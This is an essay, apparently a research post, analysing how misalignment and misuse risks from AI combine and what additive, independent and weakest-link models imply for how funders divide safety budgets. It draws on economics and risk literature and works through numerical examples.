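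Hicks and Allen mention one exception. If S1 or S2 is zero, the second term vanishes and S12 keeps its sign under any increasing rescaling. The zero marginal return also stays zero, so if more work on the strong route adds nothing to survival, as the weakest-link rule implies, it adds nothing on any increasing scale.

### What a ranking can reveal

The rescaling formula applies to one allocation at a time, but a funder ranks many allocations, and a single rescaling has to fit them all. Allen's argument therefore left open whether a whole pattern of choices could rule out complementarity. In *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, Chambers and Echenique (2006) criticise Allen's argument for this gap but show that its conclusion was largely right.

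Supermodularity is the general form of the Edgeworth–Pareto condition. For two bundles x and y, let x∨y contain the larger amount of each input and x∧y the smaller. A function u is supermodular if, for every such pair,

u(x∨y) + u(x∧y) ≥ u(x) + u(y).

A function of two kinds of effort is supermodular if raising one never lowers the gain from raising the other. Chambers and Echenique prove that a supermodular function can represent any preferences over a finite lattice, such as a grid of effort levels, as long as more is always preferred to less.

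If a ranking is complete, we can number the allocations from worst to best with powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), giving ties the same number. If neither x nor y has more of everything, x∨y is strictly better than both. Its number is then at least twice that of either one, and so at least their sum, which satisfies the condition. This numbering makes the inputs complementary by stretching the top of the scale. Using −1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on stretches the bottom instead, and makes the inputs look like substitutes under the same preferences.

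Purchases at different prices are no more informative. Chambers and Echenique show that if any utility function can explain a finite record of such purchases, a supermodular one can. In the published version, *Supermodularity and preferences* (2009), they identify exactly what supermodularity requires of preferences when more is never worse. Roughly, if raising one input is a strict improvement when the other is low, it must also be a strict improvement when the other is high. In *Infinite supermodularity and preferences*, Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang find that a much stronger version of supermodularity imposes no further restriction.

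Preferences that are indifferent between some options can therefore be informative. One example in the 2006 paper has two inputs, each of which alone achieves as much as both together. Two perfect safeguards against the same danger would work this way. Adding the first helps and adding the second makes no further difference, so they are substitutes on every scale. Conversely, if neither of two projects helps unless the other is also complete, they are complements on every scale.

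A ranking can also fit each of two assumptions separately but conflict with the two together. Chambers and Echenique describe a buyer who takes one unit of X and two of Y at prices of 2 and 1.1, and later takes two of X and one of Y at prices of 2.1 and 1. On the second occasion Y is cheaper and the buyer could have afforded the first bundle with money to spare, but buys less Y. Either a supermodular utility function or a concave one, which has diminishing returns built in, can explain these purchases. No function with both properties can, because together they imply that a richer buyer facing the same prices doesn't buy less of either good.

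A related question is when a ranking of allocations is additive, meaning that it can be written as a sum with one term for each route. Gérard Debreu in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, worked out conditions for this. With three or more routes that matter, the main condition is that trade-offs among some of them do not depend on the levels of the rest. With two routes, the trade-offs must also be consistent with one another. Write (1, 2) for one unit of effort on misalignment and two on misuse. If (1, 2) is as good as (2, 1), and (2, 3) is as good as (3, 2), then (1, 3) must be as good as (3, 1). Both results also need technical assumptions, which amount to effort varying smoothly enough for small differences on one route to be matched on the other.

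The weakest-link rule fails these conditions because the funder prefers more misuse work only when misuse is the worst route, so the ranking of misuse efforts depends on the state of misalignment. The independent rule meets them because log S is a sum. A funder whose choices pass every test for additivity may therefore still believe that the routes are complementary in survival probability. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, log S is the only scale on which that funder's ranking becomes a sum, but that doesn't make it the scale the funder should care about.

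### Why survival probability is the natural scale

Chambers and Echenique accept that supermodularity has real consequences where the quantities themselves matter. Their example is Gary Becker's model of marriage, in which each couple produces a surplus and the aim is to maximise the total. If a taller partner adds more surplus for a tall person than for a short one, the best matching pairs tall with tall. The analyst isn't free to rescale each couple's surplus, because that could change which matching has the highest total.

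Probabilities of survival have a similar fixed meaning. Suppose the future has the value V1 if humanity avoids catastrophe and V0 if it does not. The expected value is then

V0 + (V1 − V0)·S,

which is a straight line in S. Its second derivative is zero, so the term that caused the trouble in the rescaling formula disappears. Changing V0 or V1 multiplies every gain and every interaction contrast by the same positive number, as long as survival is better than catastrophe. Nobody has to decide how much better it is. Aversion to risk makes no difference either, because with only two outcomes it can change V0 and V1 but not the straight line between them.

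Maximising another scale can lead to choices that are hard to defend. Suppose a policy is equally likely to produce a world with a 10% chance of survival or one with a 90% chance, so that humanity's overall chance of survival is 50%. Someone who maximised the expected logarithm of the survival probability would be indifferent between this policy and one that guaranteed a 30% chance, because 0.3 is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9. They would accept a chance of survival 20 percentage points lower just to avoid uncertainty about what that chance will be.

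The logarithm is still useful for some purposes, such as turning the chance of surviving a century into a sum over the separate years. Researchers who test combinations of drugs face a similar choice between differences and ratios. If a funder did value gains in log S, routes that follow the independent rule would no longer interact, and additive routes would become substitutes. For example, if each of two projects adds 10 percentage points to a survival probability of 40%, the first raises log S by about 0.22 and the second by about 0.18. If the total risk is only a few per cent, a project has almost the same value on both scales, so the choice matters most to people who think that catastrophe is fairly likely.

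A more serious objection is that survival isn't all that matters. Some futures without a catastrophe would be much better than others, and safety work may affect which one we get. Suppose work on misalignment raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, while work on political institutions doesn't change that chance but raises the value of a future in which we survive from 50% to 60% of the best possible. The institutional work adds 8 percentage points of expected value before the misalignment work and 9 after it. The two kinds of work are therefore complementary on the scale of expected value, even though the institutional work doesn't affect the probability of survival.

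Catastrophes may also be survivable. Chin's definition includes events that kill several million people, and the world could suffer one through misuse and another through misalignment. If the second did as much damage as the first, the expected damage would be the sum of the two risks multiplied by the damage from one event, however much the risks overlapped. The independent and weakest-link rules produce complementarity because, under them, a future with two catastrophes counts as no worse than a future with one. That is right for extinction or a permanent loss of human control, but much less plausible for disasters from which people recover. A funder concerned with recoverable disasters should therefore expect less complementarity than the survival probability implies, and none if a second disaster would do as much damage as the first.

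For catastrophes that end everything people value, the probability of survival remains the best scale. It requires the fewest judgements, and a gain of one percentage point means the same thing whatever the starting probability.

### Safeguards on a single route

On this scale, spreading effort can be the best policy even if the things that receive it are substitutes. Suppose a company has two independent safeguards against misuse, perhaps a filter on users' requests and a team that monitors accounts. Misuse succeeds only if both fail. Each fails with probability 1/(1 + e), where e is the effort spent on it, so the probability that both fail is

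F = 1/((1 + e1)(1 + e2)).

With a budget of two units, spending one on each safeguard leaves a failure probability of 1/4. Spending both on one safeguard leaves 1/3, so the even split is best.

But the safeguards are substitutes, because a better monitoring team leaves less for the filter to catch. If the monitoring team has nothing, the first unit spent on the filter lowers F from 100% to 50%, a gain of 50 percentage points. If the monitoring team already has a unit, the same unit spent on the filter lowers F from 50% to 25%, a gain of 25 points. The interaction contrast is therefore −25 points.

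Spreading the budget works better because returns on each safeguard diminish even faster. A second unit on the filter would lower F only from 50% to 33%, or 17 points, while a first unit on monitoring would lower it by 25 points. The best split depends on the proportion of the remaining failures that each unit removes. The first unit on either safeguard removes half of them, and the second removes only a third. If every unit removed half, any split of the budget would leave F at 25%.

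With constant returns, the company should concentrate its effort on one safeguard. Suppose each unit of effort lowers a safeguard's chance of failure by 40 percentage points. Two units on one safeguard leave a 20% chance that both fail, while one unit on each leaves 60% × 60%, or 36%. Constant returns favoured spreading for the separate risks that Elga and colleagues studied, because people have to survive every risk. With layered safeguards, only one has to work, so the chances of failure multiply.

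Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use the layered structure to analyse extinction risks in general. A risk has to get past three layers, and its probability of causing extinction is

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone (e does not stand for effort in this formula). Prevention lowers c, response lowers g and resilience lowers e. Since g and e are conditional probabilities, the formula doesn't require the layers to fail independently.

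Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times, because halving any of them halves p. The same absolute reduction in one probability lowers p more when the other layers are weak, so the layers are substitutes in the Edgeworth–Pareto sense. For example, lowering c by 10 percentage points reduces p by 2.5 points if g and e are both 50%, but by only 0.4 points if they are both 20%.

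Their case for funding all three layers rests on diminishing returns. Once a funder has taken the cheapest opportunities in one layer, another becomes equally cost-effective. This advice applies only to fairly large budgets, since a small one may run out before that point. They also make an exception for large asteroids. An impact would likely cause global damage almost at once, so response may do little, and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

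The phrase "defence in depth" can therefore mislead someone trying to infer a funder's beliefs. In this model each layer is worth less when the others are good, but supporting every layer may look like a judgement that the layers are complements. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out direct interactions between layers, which they note could strengthen or weaken other layers. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, weakening resilience, or might happen to hinder a terrorist group, strengthening prevention.

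They also leave open how to divide money between different risks, but suggest giving each risk its own c, g and e. If the same is done for each route to an AI catastrophe, efforts on two layers of the same route would be substitutes, while efforts on different routes could be additive or complementary, depending on how the routes combine.

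## How far AI risks depart from a simple sum

If q stands for the overlap between two routes, meaning the probability that both would lead to catastrophe in the same future, then

S = 1 − r1 − r2 + q.

The last term undoes the double counting in a simple sum, so the larger q is, the further the routes are from additive.

Even for extinction, which can happen only once, q can be above zero. The overlap includes every future in which misalignment and misuse would each have been enough to cause a catastrophe, even if only one catastrophe actually happens. These futures matter to a funder who wants to know what preventing misalignment would achieve, because misuse would have caused a catastrophe in them anyway.

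### From exclusive routes to a shared cause

In symbols, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on the survival probability are

max(0, 1 − r1 − r2) ≤ S ≤ 1 − max(r1, r2).

At the bottom of the range, the two catastrophes exclude each other, so the additive rule holds. This could happen if the routes needed incompatible conditions. Perhaps misuse is catastrophic only if anyone can download the most powerful models, and misalignment only if one company keeps a far more powerful system to itself.

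Two risks that sum to more than 100% must overlap. If misalignment has a risk of 80% and misuse a risk of 60%, they sum to 140%, so both must occur in at least 40% of futures. Someone who is very pessimistic about both routes therefore can't consistently use the additive rule.

Independent routes have an overlap of r1 × r2. For example, a terrorist group's ability to turn an AI system's advice into a working pathogen may be unrelated to whether a company's training methods produce a system with dangerous goals. With the earlier risks of 16% for misalignment and 10% for misuse, survival is 75.6%, which is 16% of the way from the additive figure of 74% to the weakest-link figure of 84%. This fraction always equals the larger of the two risks, as long as they sum to no more than 100%. Independence is therefore close to a simple sum when both risks are small and close to the weakest-link rule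 when one of them is very large.

At the top of the range, the smaller risk leads to catastrophe only in cases where the larger one does too. A shared cause could produce this pattern. For example, misuse might become catastrophic only if spies stole a company's best model and stripped out its safeguards, in which case the model would also escape human control and cause a catastrophe by itself. Stopping only the misuse would then not prevent a catastrophe, while better security against theft would remove both dangers.

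Dam engineers have to make the same distinctions. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages many federal dams, treats mutually exclusive, independent and correlated events separately in its guide *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019).

In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", according to the readers' notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*. He advises people to work out their conclusions first for independent risks, then for fully correlated ones and then for fully anti-correlated ones, to see how much the conclusions change. One open question in the notes is whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably.

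Risks from different AI routes are probably positively correlated, because a government or company that handles one danger badly is likely to handle others badly too. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that safeguards which look separate may fail together if they rely on the same institutions, infrastructure or sources of information. In that case, what the safeguards depend on is a better guide to safety than how many there are.

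### The interaction between independent routes

If the risks from two routes are independent, removing one percentage point of risk from route 1 raises the chance of survival by 1 − r2 points, where r2 is the risk from route 2. If r2 is 10%, the gain is 0.9 points. If r2 is 80%, the gain is only 0.2 points, because route 2 would still cause a catastrophe in four out of five cases where work on route 1 had prevented one.

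Two independent risks of 10% combine to 19%, compared with 20% under the additive rule. If two projects each cut a different one of these risks by five percentage points, either project alone raises the chance of survival by 4.5 points, and both together raise it by 9.25 points. The interaction contrast, which is the gain from doing both minus the sum of the separate gains, is 0.25 points, the product of the two reductions. If both risks were 80%, either project alone would add one point, and both together would add 2.25 points. The contrast would still be 0.25 points, but that would be a quarter of the gain from either project alone.

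A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good efficiently, turned on how much this matters in practice. Elga had posted a summary of his experiment with Zhu and Griffiths, which included a case with risks of 98%, 91% and 57%. A commenter calculated that the chance of surviving all three was only 0.0774%, and argued that real extinction risks are much smaller. If the risks change by Δr1 and Δr2, survival changes by

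−(1 − r2)Δr1 − (1 − r1)Δr2 + Δr1Δr2.

When both risks are at most 10%, the factors 1 − r1 and 1 − r2 are close to 1. If the budget is also small, the last term is negligible, so the gain is approximately the sum of the two reductions. The commenter concluded that, leaving diminishing returns aside, the whole budget should go wherever it removes the most risk per dollar.

Elga agreed that the effect is very small when all risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. He also calculated its size for somewhat bigger risks. If s1 and s2 are the chances of surviving two risks, raising s1 by a small amount x adds x × s2 to the overall chance of survival, while raising s2 by x adds x × s1. The first improvement is therefore worth s2/s1 times as much as the second. If s2 is 99%, the first is worth 10% more when s1 is 90%, and about 24% more when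 s1 is 80%. Elga called the difference "modest" when each survival chance is above 90%.

A 10% difference would change a grant decision only if the two options were otherwise almost equally good. Funders rarely know the effectiveness of safety work that precisely, so the commenter's approximation is good enough for risks this small, as long as they are independent.

With larger risks, even a route's contribution to the total becomes ambiguous. For example, independent risks of 90% and 10% leave a 9% chance of survival. Removing the smaller risk would raise survival to 10%, a gain of one point, while removing the larger one would raise it to 90%, a gain of 81 points. The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller one, but removing it increases the chance of survival by 81 times as much.

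This ambiguity affects a rule Ord proposes for dividing resources. If risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, he recommends funding each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. In this example, the funding ratio could be 9 to 1 or 81 to 1, depending on what "contribution" means. *A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics of combined risks but objects that he doesn't justify the rule. Ord credits the rule to Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose article, according to the critique, states it only as a conjecture.

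### Why small risks can still interact

Suppose one project prevents some misalignment catastrophes, another prevents some misuse catastrophes, and neither affects the other route's risk. One project can be enough to save a future that only one route threatens, but saving a future that both routes threaten takes both projects. Together, the projects therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than the sum of their separate reductions. The excess is the interaction contrast, and for any pattern of overlap it equals the probability of futures that both routes threaten and in which each project would prevent the catastrophe it targets.

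The contrast therefore lies between 0 and q, inclusive. Removing both risks completely makes it equal to q. So the overlap limits the possible gain from complementarity, however the projects work.

A shared cause can make the overlap between routes much larger than it would be if they were independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a reckless race between AI developers. Misalignment and misuse each have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if there is a race and a 2.5% chance if there isn't, and they are independent of each other in either case. Each route then has an overall risk of 10%, but both cause a catastrophe in 3.25% of futures, instead of the 1% that full independence would give.

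| | Independent | Shared race | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on each route | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Overlap | 1% | 3.25% | 10% |
| Survival probability | 81% | 83.25% | 90% |
| Gain from halving misalignment risk alone | 4.5 points | 3.4 points | 0 |
| Gain after misuse risk has also been halved | 4.75 points | 4.2 points | 5 points |
| Interaction contrast | 0.25 points | 0.8 points | 5 points |

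The risk on each route is the same in all three columns, but the contrast is twenty times as large in the third as in the first. The commenter's rule of thumb works in the first column, is noticeably wrong in the second and fails completely in the third, because small risks approximately add only if their overlap is also small.

The example also shows that removing a percentage point of risk doesn't always add the same amount to the chance of survival. The figures for the race assume that the misalignment project halves the risk whether or not there is a race, so each point it removes adds about 0.68 points to survival. If the project worked only without a race, each point removed would add almost a full point, because misuse would rarely destroy the futures it saved. But it could remove far fewer points in total, because most of the risk comes from the race.

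Preventing the race would raise survival from about 83% to 95% without any further work on either route. Ord makes a similar estimate for war between great powers, which he calls a risk factor because it makes catastrophe through other routes more likely. If he knew that the great powers wouldn't fight each other over the next century, he thinks perhaps a tenth of the total existential risk would disappear. He puts the total at about one in six, so such a war contributes more than a percentage point, which is more than most of the specific dangers in his book.

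Work on a shared cause can therefore reduce risk more than either route's own remedies would with the same resources, but it tends to make those remedies less complementary. Once the race is ruled out, the overlap falls from 3.25% to about 0.06%, and the two routes are almost additive.

### Background risk in later centuries

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people overestimate the value of reducing one danger because they ignore the others. The paper's example is a 2017 analysis by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce biological extinction risk by 1% of its current level. They assume that Earth could support ten billion people for a million years, which puts 10^16 years of human life at stake.

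Thorstad divides the total risk per century, r, into a biological part b and a background part n, so that r = b + n. The sum assumes that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen in the same century. A century of human life at this population contains 10^12 life-years. If the total risk stays the same in every century and the programme lowers biological risk only in the present one, it adds

10^12 × 0.01b/r

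life-years in expectation. If it lowers biological risk in every century, it adds

10^12 × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)).

With a biological risk of 2% per century, the original model gives a cost of about 13 cents per life-year. If the total risk is 20% per century, Thorstad's correction raises the cost to about $50 for the permanent reduction and $250 for the temporary one. Thorstad compares such figures with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, so the correction can change which cause looks better.

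This resembles the case of the funder who thinks preventing misuse is worth little while misalignment is likely to destroy the world anyway, but the mechanism is different. Thorstad's risks are additive within any one century, so removing a percentage point of biological risk raises the chance of surviving the present century by a full point, whatever the background risk is. The background risk matters because it shortens the future that survivors can expect. At a constant risk of 20% per century, people who survive the present century can expect about five centuries in total, including the present one, compared with about a hundred at 1%.

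Reductions in additive risks can be complementary when their benefits are measured over many centuries. If misalignment and misuse each pose a 10% risk in every century and never strike in the same one, humanity can expect to survive four full centuries. Permanently halving either risk raises the figure to about 5.7 centuries, a gain of 1.7. Halving the other as well raises it to nine, a further gain of 3.3, so the second reduction adds twice as much as the first. But each halving would add five percentage points to the chance of surviving the present century, with or without the other.

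How much of this applies to AI depends on how long the danger lasts. Thorstad mostly sets aside the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If people can make advanced AI safe once and for all, the risk in later centuries may be very low, and most of the discount disappears. But if every generation faces new chances for misuse, permanent progress on misuse would make surviving misalignment now considerably more valuable.

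### What published estimates imply

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century, and a 1 in 30 chance from engineered pandemics, which AI could help someone create. These risks sum to 13.3%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13% if they are independent and 10% if they overlap completely. If they are independent, cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both by 0.9 points, and cutting the AI risk by one point raises it by about 0.97.

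The risks in the whole table sum to about 19% and would combine to about 18% if they were independent. Ord's total is one in six, or about 17%. A total below the independent figure would fit his view that most risks are positively correlated, but a gap of one percentage point is too small to show this, because rounding a single entry could easily account for it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to "show the right order of magnitude".

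Estimates of the total risk vary much more than that. Thorstad cites a median estimate of 19% from attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance of civilisational collapse by the end of the century. These figures cover all dangers, not only AI, but they show how much informed people can disagree. The next table covers several levels of total risk, each assumed to come from two equal and independent AI routes.

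| Overall risk | Risk on each route | Gain from halving misalignment risk alone | Gain after misuse risk has been halved | Increase in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.23 points | 1.25 points | 1% |
| 19% | 10% | 4.5 points | 4.75 points | 6% |
| 50% | 29% | 10.4 points | 12.5 points | 21% |
| 90% | 68% | 10.8 points | 22.5 points | 108% |

Someone who puts the overall risk at 5% can treat independent routes as additive with almost no error, but someone who puts it at 90% should think that success on misuse would more than double the value of the misalignment project. They could agree on how the routes combine and what fraction of the risk each project removes, and still disagree about how much complementarity matters. They would disagree most about work on a route that is already relatively safe when the other is still very dangerous.

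The optimist can ignore complementarity only if the routes are close to independent. If two routes each had a risk of 5% and overlapped completely, the overall risk would be 5%, but the weakest-link rule would apply. Judging how complementary the routes are therefore requires an estimate of their overlap as well as the total risk.

Surveys that divide the risk among scenarios don't necessarily show how far the risks depart from a simple sum. In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely various scenarios were, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now, but its question still illustrates the problem. Someone who attributes half of the catastrophes to misalignment could think the overall risk is 4% or 80%. We also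 can't tell from their answer how often another route would have led to catastrophe if misalignment had not.

Ignoring this second omission can lead to large mistakes. Suppose a respondent puts the risk from misalignment at 60% and the risk from misuse at 50%, and thinks they are independent. Both routes would lead to catastrophe in 30% of futures, and the overall risk is 80%. If each route is equally likely to come first in those 30%, the respondent will attribute 45 percentage points of the total to misalignment and 35 to misuse. Completely solving misalignment would raise survival from 20% to 50%, a gain of 30 points rather than the 45 that a funder would expect from reading these figures as additive risks. In the other 15% of futures, misuse would cause a catastrophe instead.

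The same mistake is tiny for a respondent with risks of 6% and 5%. This respondent would attribute 5.85 points to misalignment, and solving it would add 5.7 points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. This kind of survey therefore misleads funders most about the views of the most pessimistic respondents, unless it also includes a question about how often a second route would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

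## What more work on an already-strong route is worth

Suppose misalignment and misuse each started with a 16% risk, and each unit of effort halves the risk on its route. Misuse has received three units, which cut its risk to 2%, and misalignment has received none. A funder is now considering a fourth unit on misuse.

The next unit of misuse work would lower misuse risk from 2% to 1%. The first unit lowered it by eight percentage points, so diminishing returns have already made this work much less productive. How much the one-point reduction adds to the probability of survival depends on the combination rule. The table shows the gain in percentage points, first with misalignment risk at 16% and then after four units of effort have lowered it to 1%.

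| Misalignment risk | Where the next unit goes | Additive | Independent | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Misuse (2% to 1%) | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 16% | Misalignment (16% to 8%) | 8 | 7.84 | 8 |
| 1% | Misuse (2% to 1%) | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1% | Misalignment (1% to 0.5%) | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0 |

The fourth unit of work on misuse lowers misuse risk by one percentage point whether misalignment risk is 16% or 1%. Under the additive rule, its value is one point in both cases. Under the independent rule, its value rises from 0.84 to 0.99 points as misalignment risk falls, because people are then more likely to escape misalignment as well. Under the weakest-link rule, it rises from zero to one point. The interaction contrasts are 0, 0.15 and 1. Only complementarity can change the unit's value when misuse risk starts at the same level.

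A funder would now choose misuse over misalignment under all three rules, so the switch says little about which rule the funder believes.

### The price at which the decision reverses

So far, a unit has taken the same resources on both routes. But work on a strong route can take fewer resources, perhaps because a company only has to extend a filter it already runs. Suppose a unit on misuse takes a twentieth of the resources of a unit on misalignment.

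For the price of the misuse unit, the funder could buy a twentieth of a unit on misalignment. That would lower misalignment risk from 16% to

16% × (1/2)^(1/20) ≈ 15.45%,

a gain of about 0.55 points if the risks sum. The misuse unit gains a full point, so it is the better purchase. It also wins under the independent rule, by 0.84 points to about 0.53. A funder who believes in the weakest link would still refuse it. If the risks actually sum, that refusal costs about 0.45 points of survival each time such a choice comes up.

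To find the break-even price, let c be the cost of the misuse unit as a fraction of a misalignment unit. Under the additive rule, the two purchases are equally good when

16 × (1 − 2^(−c)) = 1.

This gives 2^(−c) = 15/16, so

c = log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.093.

Misuse work is the better buy if it costs less than about 9.3% as much as misalignment work. A whole unit of misalignment work gains eight times as much as a whole unit of misuse work, but the threshold is below one eighth (12.5%) because the early part of a unit removes more risk than the later part.

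The break-even price rises as misalignment improves:

| Misalignment risk | Break-even price, additive | Break-even price, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.093 | 0.079 |
| 8% | 0.193 | 0.180 |
| 4% | 0.415 | 0.405 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 |

Under the weakest-link rule, none of these rows has a break-even price, because a unit of work on misuse alone gains nothing until misalignment risk is below 2%.

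A funder can make this decision without knowing the exact rule. At a twentieth of the cost, the decision depends on how often misalignment would destroy the futures that the misuse project saves from misuse. If it would destroy 45% of them, the project gains 0.55 points, roughly what the same money would achieve on misalignment. The misuse project is therefore worth funding if the proportion is clearly below 45%.

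Suppose a funder is unsure which rule is right, and gives the additive rule a probability p and the weakest-link rule the rest. On the same figures, the misuse unit would gain p points in expectation, compared with about 0.55 for misalignment under either rule, so the misuse unit is the better purchase if p is above about 55%. If the misuse unit cost only a hundredth as much, spending that smaller amount on misalignment would gain about 0.11 points, so p would only need to be above about 11%. Very cheap work on a strong route can therefore be worth funding even if the funder thinks the weakest-link rule is probably right.

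All of this assumes that money can reduce misalignment risk. If that risk were stuck at 16%, the additive funder would spend everything on reducing misuse risk, while the weakest-link funder would expect no benefit from work on either route.

### A dispute about causes of death

Health economists have debated a very similar question. William Dow, Tomas Philipson and Xavier Sala-i-Martin pointed out in 1999 that a person dies at the earliest age at which any one cause would kill them. If cancer would kill someone at 70 and heart disease at 80, preventing only the heart disease adds nothing to their lifespan. They concluded that people tend to bring the causes into balance, and that progress against one cause makes preventing the others more worthwhile.

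Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, accepts this reasoning for people who know when each cause would kill them. But people don't know that, and Chang shows that the minimum rule then fails. In the simplest version, each cause has a constant chance of killing a person in any short period, called its hazard rate. If the causes are independent, the hazard rates sum, and life expectancy is

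L = 1/(λ1 + λ2 + … + λn),

where λ_i is the hazard rate of cause i.

For example, suppose cancer has a hazard rate of 2% a year and heart disease 1%. Life expectancy would be 50 years with cancer alone, 100 years with heart disease alone, and about 33 years with both. Halving the hazard from heart disease would raise life expectancy with both diseases from 33 to 40 years. Someone who estimated life expectancy as the minimum of 50 and 100 would wrongly expect no gain from work on heart disease.

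The two kinds of prevention are still complementary, like permanent reductions in additive risks over many centuries. If doctors had already halved the cancer hazard, halving the heart disease hazard would add 17 years instead of 7. Chang proves that the cross-derivative is positive in this model whenever spending lowers each hazard. The deadliest cause is still the best target for a given proportional cut, because a 1% cut in one hazard raises life expectancy by roughly 1% times that hazard's share of the total, or about 0.67% for cancer and 0.33% for heart disease.

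The same error with AI is to conclude that only the worst route matters because humanity has to survive every route. That conclusion holds in any single future where misalignment is certain to cause a catastrophe, just as it holds for a patient who is certain to die of cancer at 70. But a funder doesn't know which future will happen. In some futures only misuse is fatal, and work on misuse saves those even if misalignment is the larger risk overall. The weakest-link rule, that only the worst route matters, requires that misuse is never fatal unless misalignment is too, which is a much stronger assumption than misalignment being the larger risk.

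### Mistaking complementarity for diminishing returns

The opposite error is to treat complementary routes as additive. Suppose the weakest-link rule is correct, but the funder believes the risks sum and buys the misuse unit at a twentieth of the cost. The funder expects to gain one point but gains nothing, and gives up the 0.55 points the money would have gained on misalignment. An evaluation of the grant might not reveal the error, because misuse risk did fall from 2% to 1%.

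A funder who looked only at overall survival could make a different mistake. Suppose the funder somehow learned that the last misuse grant had not improved the chance of survival, and concluded that the good misuse projects had run out. If misalignment risk later fell to 1%, the funder would still expect almost nothing from misuse work, even though the next unit of it would now raise the chance of survival by a full percentage point. Worse, the funder might keep paying for misalignment work, which would not help until misuse risk fell.

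*Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions* describes how people's responses can add to such an error. A person has more reason to prevent one disease if they are likely to survive the others. A public health programme can therefore save more lives than its direct medical effect alone, by also encouraging people to protect themselves against other causes of death. Similarly, progress on misalignment could attract new funders to work on misuse, and an estimate that holds their spending constant would leave out that benefit.

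Complementarity also makes it risky to judge projects one at a time. If both routes are at 2% under the weakest-link rule, one unit on either misalignment or misuse alone gains nothing, but one unit on each gains a full point. A funder who assessed the proposals separately would reject both.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give a similar warning about disasters that make people poorer without ending civilisation. In one example, two catastrophes would each halve future consumption. People would give up 33% of their consumption, now and in the future, to avert one if it were the only danger, and 40% if the other were also coming, because a further loss hurts more when people are already poor. Yet they would give up only 60% to avert both, rather than 80%. If averting each one costs 35%, it is best to avert exactly one, even though each project looks worthwhile on its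 own.

Martin and Pindyck also reject the plan of averting the most serious catastrophe and then deciding about the rest. They describe a case with three catastrophes in which the first is the best one to avert if society can avert only one, but the best overall policy is to avert the second and third and accept the first.

Another danger makes preventing extinction less valuable or leaves its value unchanged. But people survive Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes and have to live with the combined losses, so another danger makes preventing those catastrophes more valuable. A funder worried about recoverable disasters might therefore value work on a strong route more while the weak route is still dangerous.

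### When the distinction makes no difference

One could object that all this has little practical use. With misalignment at 16% and misuse at 2%, a unit on misalignment gains about eight points under every rule and a unit on misuse gains at most one, so the funder should work on misalignment whatever the explanation.

The objection is correct if a unit of work costs the same on both routes, people and money can move freely between them, and one decision-maker controls the whole budget. The costs don't have to be equal, though. In this example, all three rules favour misalignment as long as a unit of misuse work costs more than about 9.3% as much as a unit of misalignment work.

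But costs per unit of progress may differ enormously between routes, and Ord's proportional rule is only for cases where no such difference is known. In our example, the rule would give misuse one ninth of the money whether the next unit of progress on misuse cost the same as a unit on misalignment or a hundredth as much. *A critique of The Precipice* says Ord acknowledges that tractability matters but makes almost no effort to estimate it.

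The value of more work on a route also depends on how money is currently divided. According to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, policymakers who spend something on every risk should get the same marginal return from each. If earlier funders had already divided their money this way, a high residual risk would be no reason to prefer a route, because its remaining projects would be correspondingly expensive.

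### Starting before the weak route improves

Even under the weakest-link rule, whether to wait until misalignment is under control before spending more on misuse depends on how long the misuse work takes. The rule applies to the state of both routes when the danger arrives, and a programme to train biosecurity experts may need years to produce results.

Suppose other people are working on misalignment and have a probability p of lowering it from 16% to 1% in time. The funder must choose now between a whole unit on misuse and a twentieth of a unit on misalignment, which cost the same. Under the weakest-link rule, the misuse unit gains one point if the others succeed and nothing if they fail. The misalignment money gains nothing if they succeed, because misuse is then the worst route, and about 0.55 points if they fail. Misuse is the better choice if

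p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.55,

which means that p must be above about 35%. Even someone who is certain of the weakest-link rule should therefore buy the misuse work now if the others have a reasonable chance of success.

For an additive funder, the prospects for misalignment affect only what the money could achieve elsewhere. In this example, the funder would buy the misuse unit even if the others were sure to fail, because one point is more than 0.55.

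The funder may also have reason to wait, because safeguards built for today's models may be obsolete by the time the danger is greatest. If misuse work becomes obsolete quickly and the weakest-link rule holds, the funder should save the money until misalignment risk falls. The funder should start early if the work lasts and takes a long time.

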